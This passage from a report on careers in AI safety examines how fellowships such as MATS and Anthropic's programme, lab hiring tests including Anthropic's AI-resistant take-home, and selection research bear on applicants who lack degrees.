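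Twelve weeks is often too short to produce publishable research. In a review of a 2024 cohort, MATS reports that almost all the fellows who stayed on after the main programme felt they had only just built up momentum by the end of it and were far from publishable results. Most fellows now apply for an extension of six or twelve months. *Applying to MATS* estimates that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. To continue, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. Because the success rate is so high, an employer can learn little from the fact that a fellow got an extension, but might have questions about a fellow who failed to get one.

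At the end of a fellowship, the mentor can give a fellow a reference based on months of work. But applicants also need references to get in. MATS sends its own questions to some applicants' referees, and Anthropic and OpenAI ask for references too. A manager from an ordinary programming job might be an acceptable referee, but someone who has only worked alone will have trouble finding one.

Finally, she meets employers, and sometimes her mentor works for one. Anthropic's researchers supervise its fellows, so the fellowship works as a long job trial, though the fellows are not employees. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship and expects many fellows to join participating organisations. On Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, Michael Chen says he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately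 afterwards.

Fellows can also meet future co-founders. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, towards the end of his doctorate. In a testimonial on MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he writes that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let them see each other's work before committing to anything, an opportunity his doctorate alone had not given him.

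The same page has a testimonial from Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who writes that he has "no academic background". After MATS he worked for METR as a contractor, evaluating GPT-4 before its release, and then co-founded a company that tests AI models. He may be an example of a fellowship replacing a degree, although "no academic background" could also mean that he had a degree but no research experience. MATS chose the testimonials, so an alumnus who never found work would be unlikely to appear there.

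### Length, pay and education rules

The table compares four fellowships. Its figures come from MATS's terms for winter 2027, a July 2026 copy of the fellowship advertisement by Anthropic (2026), Constellation's page for its January 2026 cohort, and *Winter Fellowship 2026* by GovAI, a London organisation that researches AI governance.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | All backgrounds; fellows must be at least 18 |
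| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, with a possible extension | $3,850 a week, plus benefits | No PhD needed; the company's minimum for full-time staff does not apply |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month (about $1,940 a week) | Relevant technical or other experience |
| GovAI | 3 months | £11,000 in total (about £920 a week) | No strict degree requirements |

An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, and a MATS fellow $19,200 in twelve weeks, though MATS also pays for housing. A fellowship also takes much less time than a PhD. In the break-even model used above for the PhD, if a person is half as productive as usual during training and 10% more productive afterwards, twelve weeks of training would break even in less than a year and a half, or about four and a half years with a six-month extension. A five-year PhD with the same benefit would need 30 years. However, a PhD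 can teach far more, since a fellow may finish only one project.

Anthropic's education rule is unusual because it is more lenient for fellows than for employees. Full-time staff need a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", but according to the advertisement, this rule does not apply to the fellowship. Someone without a degree can therefore become a fellow, do well, and cite that experience when applying for a permanent job.

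Anthropic also says on the programme's page that fellows need no machine learning experience or published papers. But it asks in the advertisement for fluent Python and a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics or physics, which most people get at university. OpenAI (2026) says it will prioritise research ability, technical judgement and execution over "specific credentials" in its pilot fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Open entry rules do not guarantee a varied intake, and almost all the MATS fellows counted earlier had been to college.

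Immigration rules can exclude people who meet a fellowship's education requirements. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A researcher living in India usually can't apply, even with a doctorate, although the fellowship is open to dropouts. MATS arranges American visas for its foreign fellows.

The programmes are also hard to get into. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's executive directors, once put its acceptance rate at about 15%, which matches the figures for winter 2023–24. By summer 2026 it was about 5%. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but there is no figure for how many people applied.

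### What happened to the fellows

In its August 2026 call for applications, MATS claimed that 75% of alumni who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. A year earlier, it had claimed that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in the field. The drop may mean that jobs have become harder to get, or only that the newest alumni had less time to find one. MATS did not explain in either announcement how it counted alumni it had lost touch with, or whether it counted doctoral students working on safety as employed in the field.

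Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that more than 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. According to the July advertisement, 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. The two hiring figures are compatible, since cohorts differ and some people turn offers down. Neither is comparable to MATS's 75%, which covers jobs anywhere in the field rather than at one company. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety.

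These organisations are describing their own programmes, and they want good people to apply. They are probably not inventing the numbers, because alumni could easily contradict them, but a reader can't check who they counted as working in AI safety.

MATS's review of its 2024 extension is more detailed, though now dated. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to stay on, and they worked from April to July. About five months later, it surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three (17%) had no job. Four (22%) were doing a PhD, so for some people a fellowship led into a degree or back to one. MATS reports the PhDs in a separate breakdown, so some of those students may also be among the eleven.

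Six of the 18 people working full-time on AI safety were independent researchers, who need a funder but no employer. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, but in a technical role outside safety. In an earlier survey of 16 people from the same group, most worried that they lacked the experience for technical jobs. Some mentioned that top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which a few months of research did not replace.

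Anthropic's later figures look much better for anyone who wants to work at a lab, probably in part because its fellows work with the people who may hire them, while a MATS fellow with a mentor elsewhere has to start again with each employer. Hiring also changed between 2024 and 2026, and the two programmes may attract different people, so the gap doesn't measure how much a mentor inside the company helps.

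MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what they got out of the program. The unsigned May 2026 analysis that contains the applicant figures also covers this survey. MATS used 106 of the 123 responses, which came mostly from recent cohorts. The survey was voluntary, and alumni with good news were probably more eager to respond.

| What MATS gave them | Times named |
|---|---|
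| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill and credentials seem to have mattered about equally to these alumni. The analyst concludes that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often, but skill ranks first in the table, with 32 mentions. The conclusion makes more sense if the résumé, connections and the reference are combined, since alumni named them 75 times in total. But this compares three answers with one. Some people also gave several answers, since the 126 answers outnumber the participants, so one person may account for three of the 75.

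The analysis also includes a table of employers, but its percentages can't be read as employment rates. The categories must overlap, because 94% of respondents from one recent cohort appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under frontier labs. The publication figures are more believable, and they show how long research takes. Of the 20 respondents whose latest stay was the extension after cohort 7.0, 75% had published something since joining, compared with 33% of the 18 whose latest stay was the extension after cohort 8.0, which had barely begun.

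In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how the programme had helped with those applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skill and 38% mentioned having something to show employers.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

As with the Thiel Fellowship, the success of alumni doesn't show how much the programme contributed. A programme that accepts 5% of applicants should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. If 75 out of 100 fellows work in AI safety, and 60 of those 75 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added only 15 people to the field.

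Fellows' accounts are some evidence that a fellowship does more than select strong candidates. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, and only 8% said MATS had not helped them progress through hiring rounds. One respondent to the review of the extension believed that a job offer "probably only happened because of MATS". Others were less sure they had gained, and one thought staying in a job as a machine-learning engineer would have made them a better engineer because the problems there were harder. None of them could know what would have happened without MATS, and people who enjoyed a programme may well give it too much credit.

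Kidd wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejects were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience of AI safety, who could not find anything better to do. He thought fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get funding, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope to find a mentor there. By that standard, a fellowship could help a good deal by providing a mentor. But his description of the rejected applicants also implies that many people who narrowly miss a place are about as good as some who get one.

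It would therefore be fair to make the comparison suggested above for the Thiel Fellowship here too, between the last applicant each mentor accepts and the first one left out. Economists call this a regression discontinuity when a score decides who gets in. MATS has the records for this, because it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026. It would have to find out what they did next in the same way as for its alumni, for instance from public profiles.

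One MATS cohort would be too small to give a reliable answer. If 65% of 63 people on the waiting list ended up in AI safety, against 75% of the 63 fellows who only just got in, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points. With five cohorts of that size, the margin would shrink to about seven points, and MATS could be fairly confident that the difference was real.

Some of the runners-up would later become fellows themselves. About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and mentors put 15.2% of these returning applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Suppose a place at MATS raises a person's chance of working in the field by 15 points, and a third of the runners-up get in at a later attempt. Fellows and runners-up would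 then differ by only ten points. Dividing the ten by two-thirds, the difference in the share of each group that attended, recovers the 15. Leaving the later fellows out of the comparison would be a mistake, because the runners-up who try again may be the most determined.

Another method is to compare people who had similar options and chose differently. Ge, Isaac and Miller (2018) used a version of it to study American colleges in *Elite Schools and Opting In*. Men who had attended more selective colleges earned more, but the advantage disappeared once the economists accounted for where the men had applied and been accepted. If fellowships resemble elite colleges, much of their alumni's success comes from selection. Fellowships may differ, since a MATS fellow works closely with a mentor on the kind of work employers want. The method would also be hard to use here, because people who turn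 down a fellowship have often just accepted a job.

Even a fellowship that teaches nothing could get the unknown programmer hired, because it gives employers who would have ignored her CV a reason to read it. It hardly matters to her whether she gets the job through skill or through the signal, but it matters to the field. If employers would fill the same 50 jobs either way, a fellowship that only signals ability changes who gets them, and the field gains only if those people are better than the ones employers would otherwise have hired. A fellowship that trains people also makes them better at the jobs they get.

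### How a substitute becomes a requirement

The more good candidates do a fellowship, the worse it looks not to have done one. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, half of them are strong, and only strong people get fellowships. If ten of the strong applicants have done one, 40 of the other 90 are strong (44%), and it would be a mistake for an employer to ignore them. If 40 have done one, only ten of the other 60 are strong (17%), and a busy employer may stop reading their applications. A strong programmer without a fellowship then has a much worse chance of being hired, even though she is just as able and no employer has made a fellowship a requirement.

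She then has to do a fellowship even if she has nothing to learn from it. So do other people who could have started work straight away, which increases competition for places. Programmes with many good applicants will tend to pick those who have already done some research, because they seem less risky. Someone with neither a degree nor research experience then can't get a fellowship either, so she is still shut out.

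There are signs that this has begun. MATS's acceptance rate has fallen by about two-thirds since the winter of 2023–24, and many people apply more than once. TilmanR, who has organised a fellowship, suggests in *TilmanR's Shortform* that programmes gain prestige as they grow older and larger, and then attract people who want the prestige. A contributor to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* made a grid that sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be, with MATS, Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships in the highest stage. The contributor filled it in with the help of an AI model and called the placements rough, but the grid presents the leading fellowships as something people prepare for, perhaps by doing a less competitive one first.

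A few people already do more than one fellowship. Some fellows who finished the 2024 extension wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. Recruitment is also fairly concentrated. Constellation runs Astra, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, and handles enquiries from applicants to OpenAI's. An applicant whom Constellation's recruiters underestimate may therefore meet the same recruiters when applying again.

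So far, applicants face pressure to do a fellowship but no formal requirement. Anthropic's minimum for full-time staff is a degree or equivalent experience, with no mention of a fellowship, and most of its staff can't have done one, since its own programme has had only a few hundred fellows. If a fellowship were required, it would be a lighter burden than a degree because it lasts months and is paid, but it would shut out more people. A student rejected by one university can usually find another, whereas MATS had about 120 places for 2,200 applicants in summer 2026.

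## How do AI labs test engineers without relying on degrees?

A programmer with neither a degree nor a fellowship can apply for a job directly. On its careers page, Anthropic tells applicants, "We care about what you can do, not where you learned to do it." Anthropic and other employers in the field assess applicants through a series of tests and interviews. A degree can still help at several of these stages, even where the employer doesn't ask for one.

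The table shows how five employers assess technical candidates after reading their applications. It draws on OpenAI's *Interview guide*, METR's *Careers*, Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*, *Careers* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and a May 2026 copy of FAR.AI's job advertisement *Research Engineer*.

| Employer | Tests | Interviews | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One or more; the format varies by team | An introductory call, then usually 4–6 hours with 4–6 people | None listed |
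| METR | A coding test and one or more take-home tasks | Technical and behavioural | Usually about 2 days, paid |
| Apollo Research | A take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours | A 30-minute call, then usually four interviews of an hour each | None listed |
| UK AISI | One or two | Two to four | None listed |
| FAR.AI | A 72-minute programming test | Two | Up to a week, paid |

Apollo's stages add up to about seven hours. METR may leave out some of the stages listed for it.

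### The first reading of the CV

A degree probably matters most before the tests begin, when a recruiter decides who gets to take them. In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a recorded talk for job seekers, Sarah Warkov said she reviewed more than 1,000 applicants a month for the robotics teams. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours, or about half of her working month. Anyone reading that quickly has to rely on things they can recognise at a glance, such as the name of a famous university.

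Warkov said her decision was "rarely about a single credential". She looks for people who have built something from start to finish, preferably with figures for how many people used it or how much money it saved. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés. Apollo wants a record of authorship that "speaks louder than credentials", such as programs built from scratch. UK AISI requires a record of relevant, high-quality public work in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which has a June 2026 deadline. Blog posts count as well as papers, and the advertisement lists no degree.

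This helps people without degrees only if they have had the time to build something and are free to share it. A programmer whose best work belongs to a former employer may have little to show. Employers can also ask for experience instead of education. When METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its cloud systems, it listed no degree requirement but wanted at least eight years of professional experience, which a 20-year-old who has just left university can't have.

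Recruiters who don't insist on degrees still use other credentials. Warkov searches Rubik's Cube competition records for people to approach, because she thinks a lot of smart people win them. In 2009, Yudkowsky looked for olympiad results for much the same reason. UK AISI describes training through MATS or a similar programme as a "useful signal" for research scientists, though it doesn't expect every candidate to have it.

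Even a fair test can't correct a biased choice of who takes it. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply, half with a degree from a famous university and half with no degree. A recruiter invites 75 from the first group and 25 from the second to take the test. The examiners never see a CV, and one in five of those invited from each group passes. Of the 20 people who pass, 15 have a degree from a famous university.

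An employer could use its own records to check whether its recruiters demand more of candidates without degrees. If those candidates passed the test much more often than graduates did, recruiters were probably holding them to a higher standard in the initial screening. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo gives feedback on résumés, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the lack of a degree was the reason. Anthropic normally makes applicants wait 12 months before reapplying, and Apollo makes them wait six.

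### Who hides the degree from assessors?

An employer that doesn't require a degree can still see whether an applicant has one, so hiring is degree-blind only if the employer hides this information from the people making the decision. Of the employers discussed here, only Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, describes doing anything like this.

Epoch AI first selects candidates from their anonymised answers on its application form and looks at CVs only afterwards, according to a November 2025 copy of its *Our Hiring Process*. The procedure varies between jobs. In a June 2025 copy, Epoch AI promised to anonymise parts of the application only "when possible", but it also set a paid take-home task of five to ten hours and graded it anonymously.

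Epoch's hiring is therefore blind only at some stages. An applicant can reveal a doctorate by mentioning a thesis in an answer, and staff eventually see the CVs of applicants who advance. Hiding names and CVs at the start still does more good than hiding them later, because employers reject most applicants early on. However, somebody has to read all the answers, and applicants can ask an AI model to write them.

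The other employers don't require a degree. OpenAI describes itself as "not credential-driven" but tells candidates to prepare to discuss their "work and academic experience", so interviewers can still ask about a degree. Redwood Research asks technical applicants for experience in machine learning and software engineering and mentions no degree. METR says in its March 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests", so a degree should matter less. None of these employers tells applicants that it hides their education from assessors.

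### From the coding test to the paid trial

A timed coding test shows whether someone can write correct code quickly. METR has told people who register a general interest that the first test for some roles takes less than 45 minutes. The marker doesn't need to know who wrote the code, so a correct answer counts the same from a dropout as from a doctoral graduate. A degree can still help indirectly. Warkov advises candidates to revise data structures and algorithms, which computer-science students study in their courses and others have to learn on their own.

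A take-home task gives candidates time to understand unfamiliar code and decide what to do first. Apollo bases its task closely on the job. But sparing an evening for a task is much harder for a parent with a full-time job than for a student on holiday. METR pays for its tests, and in its older general form it promised to pay for any test it expected to take more than an hour, the length of a typical interview.

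In a live technical interview, the interviewer can ask why the candidate chose one approach over another. OpenAI expects candidates to explain their thinking aloud while they write in CoderPad, a shared editor. Warkov warns that CoderPad lacks the autocomplete and debugger many programmers are used to. Anthropic lets candidates look things up, and in July 2025 it asked them to share their screens while doing so.

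Anthropic also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews. In 2025 it explained that its candidates tended to have either a lot of experience or very little, in both engineering and research, and that it had designed the interviews accordingly. An applicant without a doctorate can therefore do worse by choosing the wrong application form.

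A discussion of past research can show whether a candidate understood the work or was only listed as an author. UK AISI's hiring process includes a research interview, and it wants research scientists who can find flaws in arguments that an AI system is safe. A good interviewer might ask which explanation the candidate tried hardest to rule out. A PhD helps because it gives the candidate several years of projects to talk about. Warkov's usual question is fairer to engineers, since she asks about the biggest technical challenge a candidate has faced and how they dealt with the obstacles.

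Some interviews are about values rather than skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests at Anthropic. One is a "culture interview", with questions about ethical dilemmas and the candidate's worldview. Whatever their degrees, someone who has spent years arguing about AI on LessWrong may find these questions easier than an equally thoughtful person who is new to them.

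Labs ask for references near the end of hiring, if at all. OpenAI may ask for them when it makes its decision. A former manager can describe how a candidate behaved over months, but people who have only worked alone have trouble finding a referee, just as they do when applying for fellowships.

A paid trial is the closest an employer can get to seeing a candidate at work before hiring them. It shows whether they ask for help at the right time and how they respond when a colleague disagrees. After the trial, the employer has little reason to care about a degree. Epoch has used two-week trials, according to another version of its hiring page. In 2024, METR's hiring process usually ended with a trial of a few weeks, but the trial now lasts about two days. FAR.AI's trials have also become shorter, from one to two weeks in *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) to a maximum of one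 week in 2026.

Employers learn less from shorter trials, but more people can take part in them. An engineer with a job can take two days off, but might have to resign to do a month's trial with no promise of an offer, which is a bigger risk than it is for an unemployed dropout.

### Optimising code for an imaginary chip

Tristan Hume, a lead on the Anthropic team that makes its AI software run faster, gives the most detailed public account of one of these tests. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes a take-home test for performance engineers. These engineers don't do safety research, but the paper shows how a lab can measure engineering skill without looking at a degree, and how AI has made this harder.

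In late 2023 Anthropic was buying far more computing hardware than its engineers could handle. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the team had time to interview, so he spent two weeks designing a test to sort them.

He wrote a program that simulates an imaginary chip, similar to the ones companies use to train AI models. Candidates receive code for this chip that does everything one step at a time. They have to rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles, or ticks of the chip, as possible. In the original version, they first had to fix a bug.

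Suppose a chip must fetch 1,000 numbers and add something to each, and every operation takes one cycle. Doing them one by one takes 2,000 cycles. If the chip can handle eight numbers at once, the work takes 250 cycles. If it can also fetch the next eight while adding to the current eight, the work takes about 126. The real task follows paths through a branching tree of data, which makes the steps much harder to combine.

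Candidates are scored on the number of cycles, so the result doesn't depend on the marker's opinion. The code can always be improved further, so the test can also separate good engineers from excellent ones. Hume avoided problems that depend on a single clever idea, because they leave too much to luck. He didn't require knowledge of deep learning. Candidates had four hours, used their own tools without anyone watching, and could get help from AI.

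About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Hume thinks it was especially useful for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. They had no long career or doctorate, but presumably had degrees. Hume gives no example of a hire who had never been to university, although the scoring would not have ruled one out. This experience doesn't show whether such tests predict performance in general.

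### How Claude kept passing the test

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have got a better score by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

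The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in less than an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that the chip's memory allowed no further improvement. Most humans made the same mistake. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way to improve further. After two hours it had matched the best human score for that time, set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

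Hume next tried a problem based on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had struggled with similar problems and it had learned from what they wrote. He then looked for a less familiar kind of problem and borrowed from computer games about programming. As of January 2026, the test consists of puzzles in a tiny, awkward programming language, and candidates try to solve each one with as few instructions as they can. They get no debugging tools, and part of the test is deciding whether to build some.

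Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried. His early impression was that candidates' scores on the new test matched the quality of their previous work. But he regrets that it resembles the job much less than the old test did. A later model may also be able to solve it, and he wrote that he was curious how long it would last.

Anthropic published the old test for anyone to try without a time limit. It invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to send their code and a résumé, so in this case applicants qualify through their work before their credentials are considered. The best human result within two hours had been about 1,790, and the best with unlimited time was well ahead of Claude's best at the time. But Opus 4.5 later reached 1,363 in a better set-up, so a score below 1,487 doesn't prove that the applicant did the work.

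### What should employers do about AI help?

The simplest response to applicants using AI is to forbid it. In February 2025, Anthropic's application form asked people not to use AI assistants at any point in the application process (Willison, 2025). Anthropic changed this policy in July (Fortune, 2025). Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) requires applicants to write their own first drafts but lets them use Claude to improve them. They may not use it in take-home tasks or live interviews unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

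A ban on AI that the employer can't enforce puts honest candidates at a disadvantage. If Anthropic had banned AI from Hume's test in May 2025, someone who secretly had Claude do the whole test would have beaten more than half of the other candidates. Hume rejected a ban partly because of the enforcement problem, but also because he wanted people to show what they could add while working with AI, as they would in the job. Among other employers, UK AISI requires candidates to be able to direct AI agents and check their work, and Apollo wants people who already use such tools every day.

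If the employer allows AI, the test may measure the model rather than the candidate. Hume considered asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude could alone. He worried that they would spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and that Claude would be far ahead by then, so their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. Allowing AI also favors candidates who can pay for the strongest model.

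Interview questions that AI can solve can still separate candidates if someone watches to make sure they work without it. Hume wrote a question in 2023, and by the following year two successive Claude models had solved both of its parts. His team still asks it, because AI can solve the team's other live questions too. But watching 1,000 people for two hours each would take one engineer about a year. Candidates also have to arrange a time and think while a stranger watches, which some good engineers do badly. Over a video call, a determined cheat may still get help from a second screen.

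Employers can also set longer tasks, because people kept an advantage over Claude in Hume's test when they had more time. But Claude improves with more time too, and Opus 4.5 cut its result from 1,579 cycles after two hours to 1,487 after eleven and a half. A candidate might need a whole weekend to stay ahead, which is a lot to ask without pay and impossible for some people with children.

More unusual problems don't take candidates longer, but they may favor people who enjoy puzzles over people who would do the job well. Hume says his team's work is now largely difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying code that Claude has written. A two-hour puzzle tests only part of that, and a candidate who fails it learns little about whether they would be good at the job.

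AI most undermines the tests that candidates take alone, which are also the easiest to mark anonymously. If employers stop trusting these tests, they will have to rely more on live interviews, past work and references, where the assessor usually knows the candidate's history. Degrees could then regain some influence even if the official requirements don't change. To prevent this, an employer could have one person supervise the test and another mark it without seeing the candidate's name or CV.

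## Do tests or degrees predict good research?

An employer deciding how much weight to give a test or a degree needs to know how well each predicts the quality of people's work. Psychologists call this predictive validity, and they measure it by comparing people's scores at selection with their later performance. They usually report the result as a correlation, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means performance rises exactly in line with them.

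### Hiring research on ordinary jobs

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, had the highest validity. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, were close behind. Years of education ranked near the bottom, not far above handwriting analysis. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed this evidence with newer studies and found lower validity for most methods.

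| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 (68%) | 0.33 (61%) |
| Structured interview | 0.51 (67%) | 0.42 (64%) |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 (62%) | 0.19 (56%) |
| Years of education | 0.10 (53%) | No new estimate |

Each percentage is a correlation converted into the share of people in the top half on the test who also end up in the top half at work, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A test that predicted nothing would give 50%.

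The figures for interviews fell mainly because earlier researchers had corrected them too much. People who already have a job tend to be more alike than the people who applied for it, which weakens any correlation measured among them. Psychologists call this range restriction and try to correct for it. The correction is large when the employer chose people by the score under study. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested current employees hired in some other way. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the correlations needed little correction.

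For structured interviews, the raw correlation in the older studies was 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The range restriction correction used a factor from only 14 of 245 studies. Sackett and colleagues dropped it and averaged the 0.37 with an estimate of 0.45 from a newer collection of studies, which gave 0.42.

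The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Its source changed from an early review of the literature to a 2005 analysis of 54 studies. Neither estimate included a correction for range restriction.

Some specialists object that the revision leaves most of the estimates uncorrected for range restriction, so they may now be too low. Sackett and colleagues tested this by assuming the strongest restriction they found plausible. That raised the estimates to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.36 for work samples, still well below the 1998 figures.

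Even the lower figures would make a difference to an employer. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the gain from a selection method by multiplying its validity, the standard deviation of output between workers, and how many standard deviations above the average applicant the average hire scores. In professional and managerial jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 48% of the average. An employer that hires the top tenth of applicants on a structured interview would therefore get people who produce about 35% more than the average applicant (0.42 × 48% × 1.75). Selecting the top tenth by years of education would gain about 8%.

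The 0.10 for education is the least well-supported number in the table. Sackett and colleagues had too little information to check it, so they left it out of their ranking. It is also based on years of education across ordinary jobs, and a doctorate in machine learning may be more informative about a research job. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues observe that the best methods sample what people will do in the job, while measures of general traits do worse. Years of education are a general measure, but a doctorate consists largely of research, so it is partly a long work sample.

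Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which don't measure research quality. Two supervisors rating the same employee agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, and they agree less about complex jobs than about simple ones. Research is even harder to rate, because mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Validity also varies between workplaces, and for structured interviews it is probably below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. The studies are a good reason for a lab to prefer structured interviews to casual ones, but they don't show how well either would identify a good alignment researcher.

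### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS has evidence from AI safety itself, because it keeps its application records and the ratings mentors give fellows during the programme. The results come from the same unsigned working analysis as the figures on applicants' education, so they are provisional.

MATS selected cohort 10.0 in three stages. First, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Then a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and about 600 of the original 2,200 applicants advanced. Finally, they applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted, and MATS made offers to those ranked highest.

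For experimental research, the score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Technical execution was 50% machine learning, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Degrees were not scored separately, although a doctorate could presumably raise the mark for research skills.

MATS gave less credit for research in less relevant fields. It multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose marks run from 1 to 5 and two applicants both get 4 for research. Someone who has studied language models keeps the 4, while someone with a doctorate in a distant subject gets 2.4. This lowers the second applicant's overall score by 0.8 points, which is more than they would lose by getting the worst mark for soft skills instead of the best.

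The combined score predicted fairly well whom mentors would choose. The analysis measures this by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The score's AUC was 0.82 among all applicants, but people with low scores never reached the mentors, which guaranteed much of that result. Among the people who did reach the last stage, it was about 0.68, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

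Mentors also wanted different skills, which limits how useful any single score can be. Mentors who study the internals of models cared most about mathematics and research skills, while those who work on overseeing AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

MATS considers the score a good filter because mentors rarely ranked people from roughly the bottom third of the last stage. This shows that the score agreed with the mentors, but nobody saw the people they passed over do research at MATS, so we can't tell whether they would have done badly. The analysis also predates any ratings of the summer 2026 fellows. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the combined score did not predict how 87 applicants did on a separate take-home task, but this was a small group that had already passed the earlier stages.

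### A test of research judgement

Some mentors also tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people.

| Grade | People | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
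| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the combined application score's AUC for these people (0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both might work better than using either alone. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* estimates a gain of about 0.05 from adding the first part of the test, but the margin of error just includes zero.

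Applicants who misused AI scored as well as the best honest applicants, so the test can probably measure research judgement only if MATS can catch people who have a model do it for them. The 24 are those whom MATS flagged, and it may have missed others.

Another problem with treating 0.63 as evidence that the test works is that mentors apparently saw the results before they ranked people, since the analyst says they disregarded high scores where there was evidence of cheating. If mentors trust a test, it will predict their choices even if it measures nothing useful. Only later performance can show whether they were right to trust it, and this cohort had none to examine yet.

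### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

MATS can make that comparison for its previous three cohorts, using a different test. Applicants took a standard coding assessment from CodeSignal, a company that sells hiring tests, and mentors later rated those admitted. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports how well the coding scores predicted admission and how closely they tracked the mentors' ratings.

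| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Good coders were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate them higher than the others who got in. In two of the three cohorts, better coders got slightly lower ratings.

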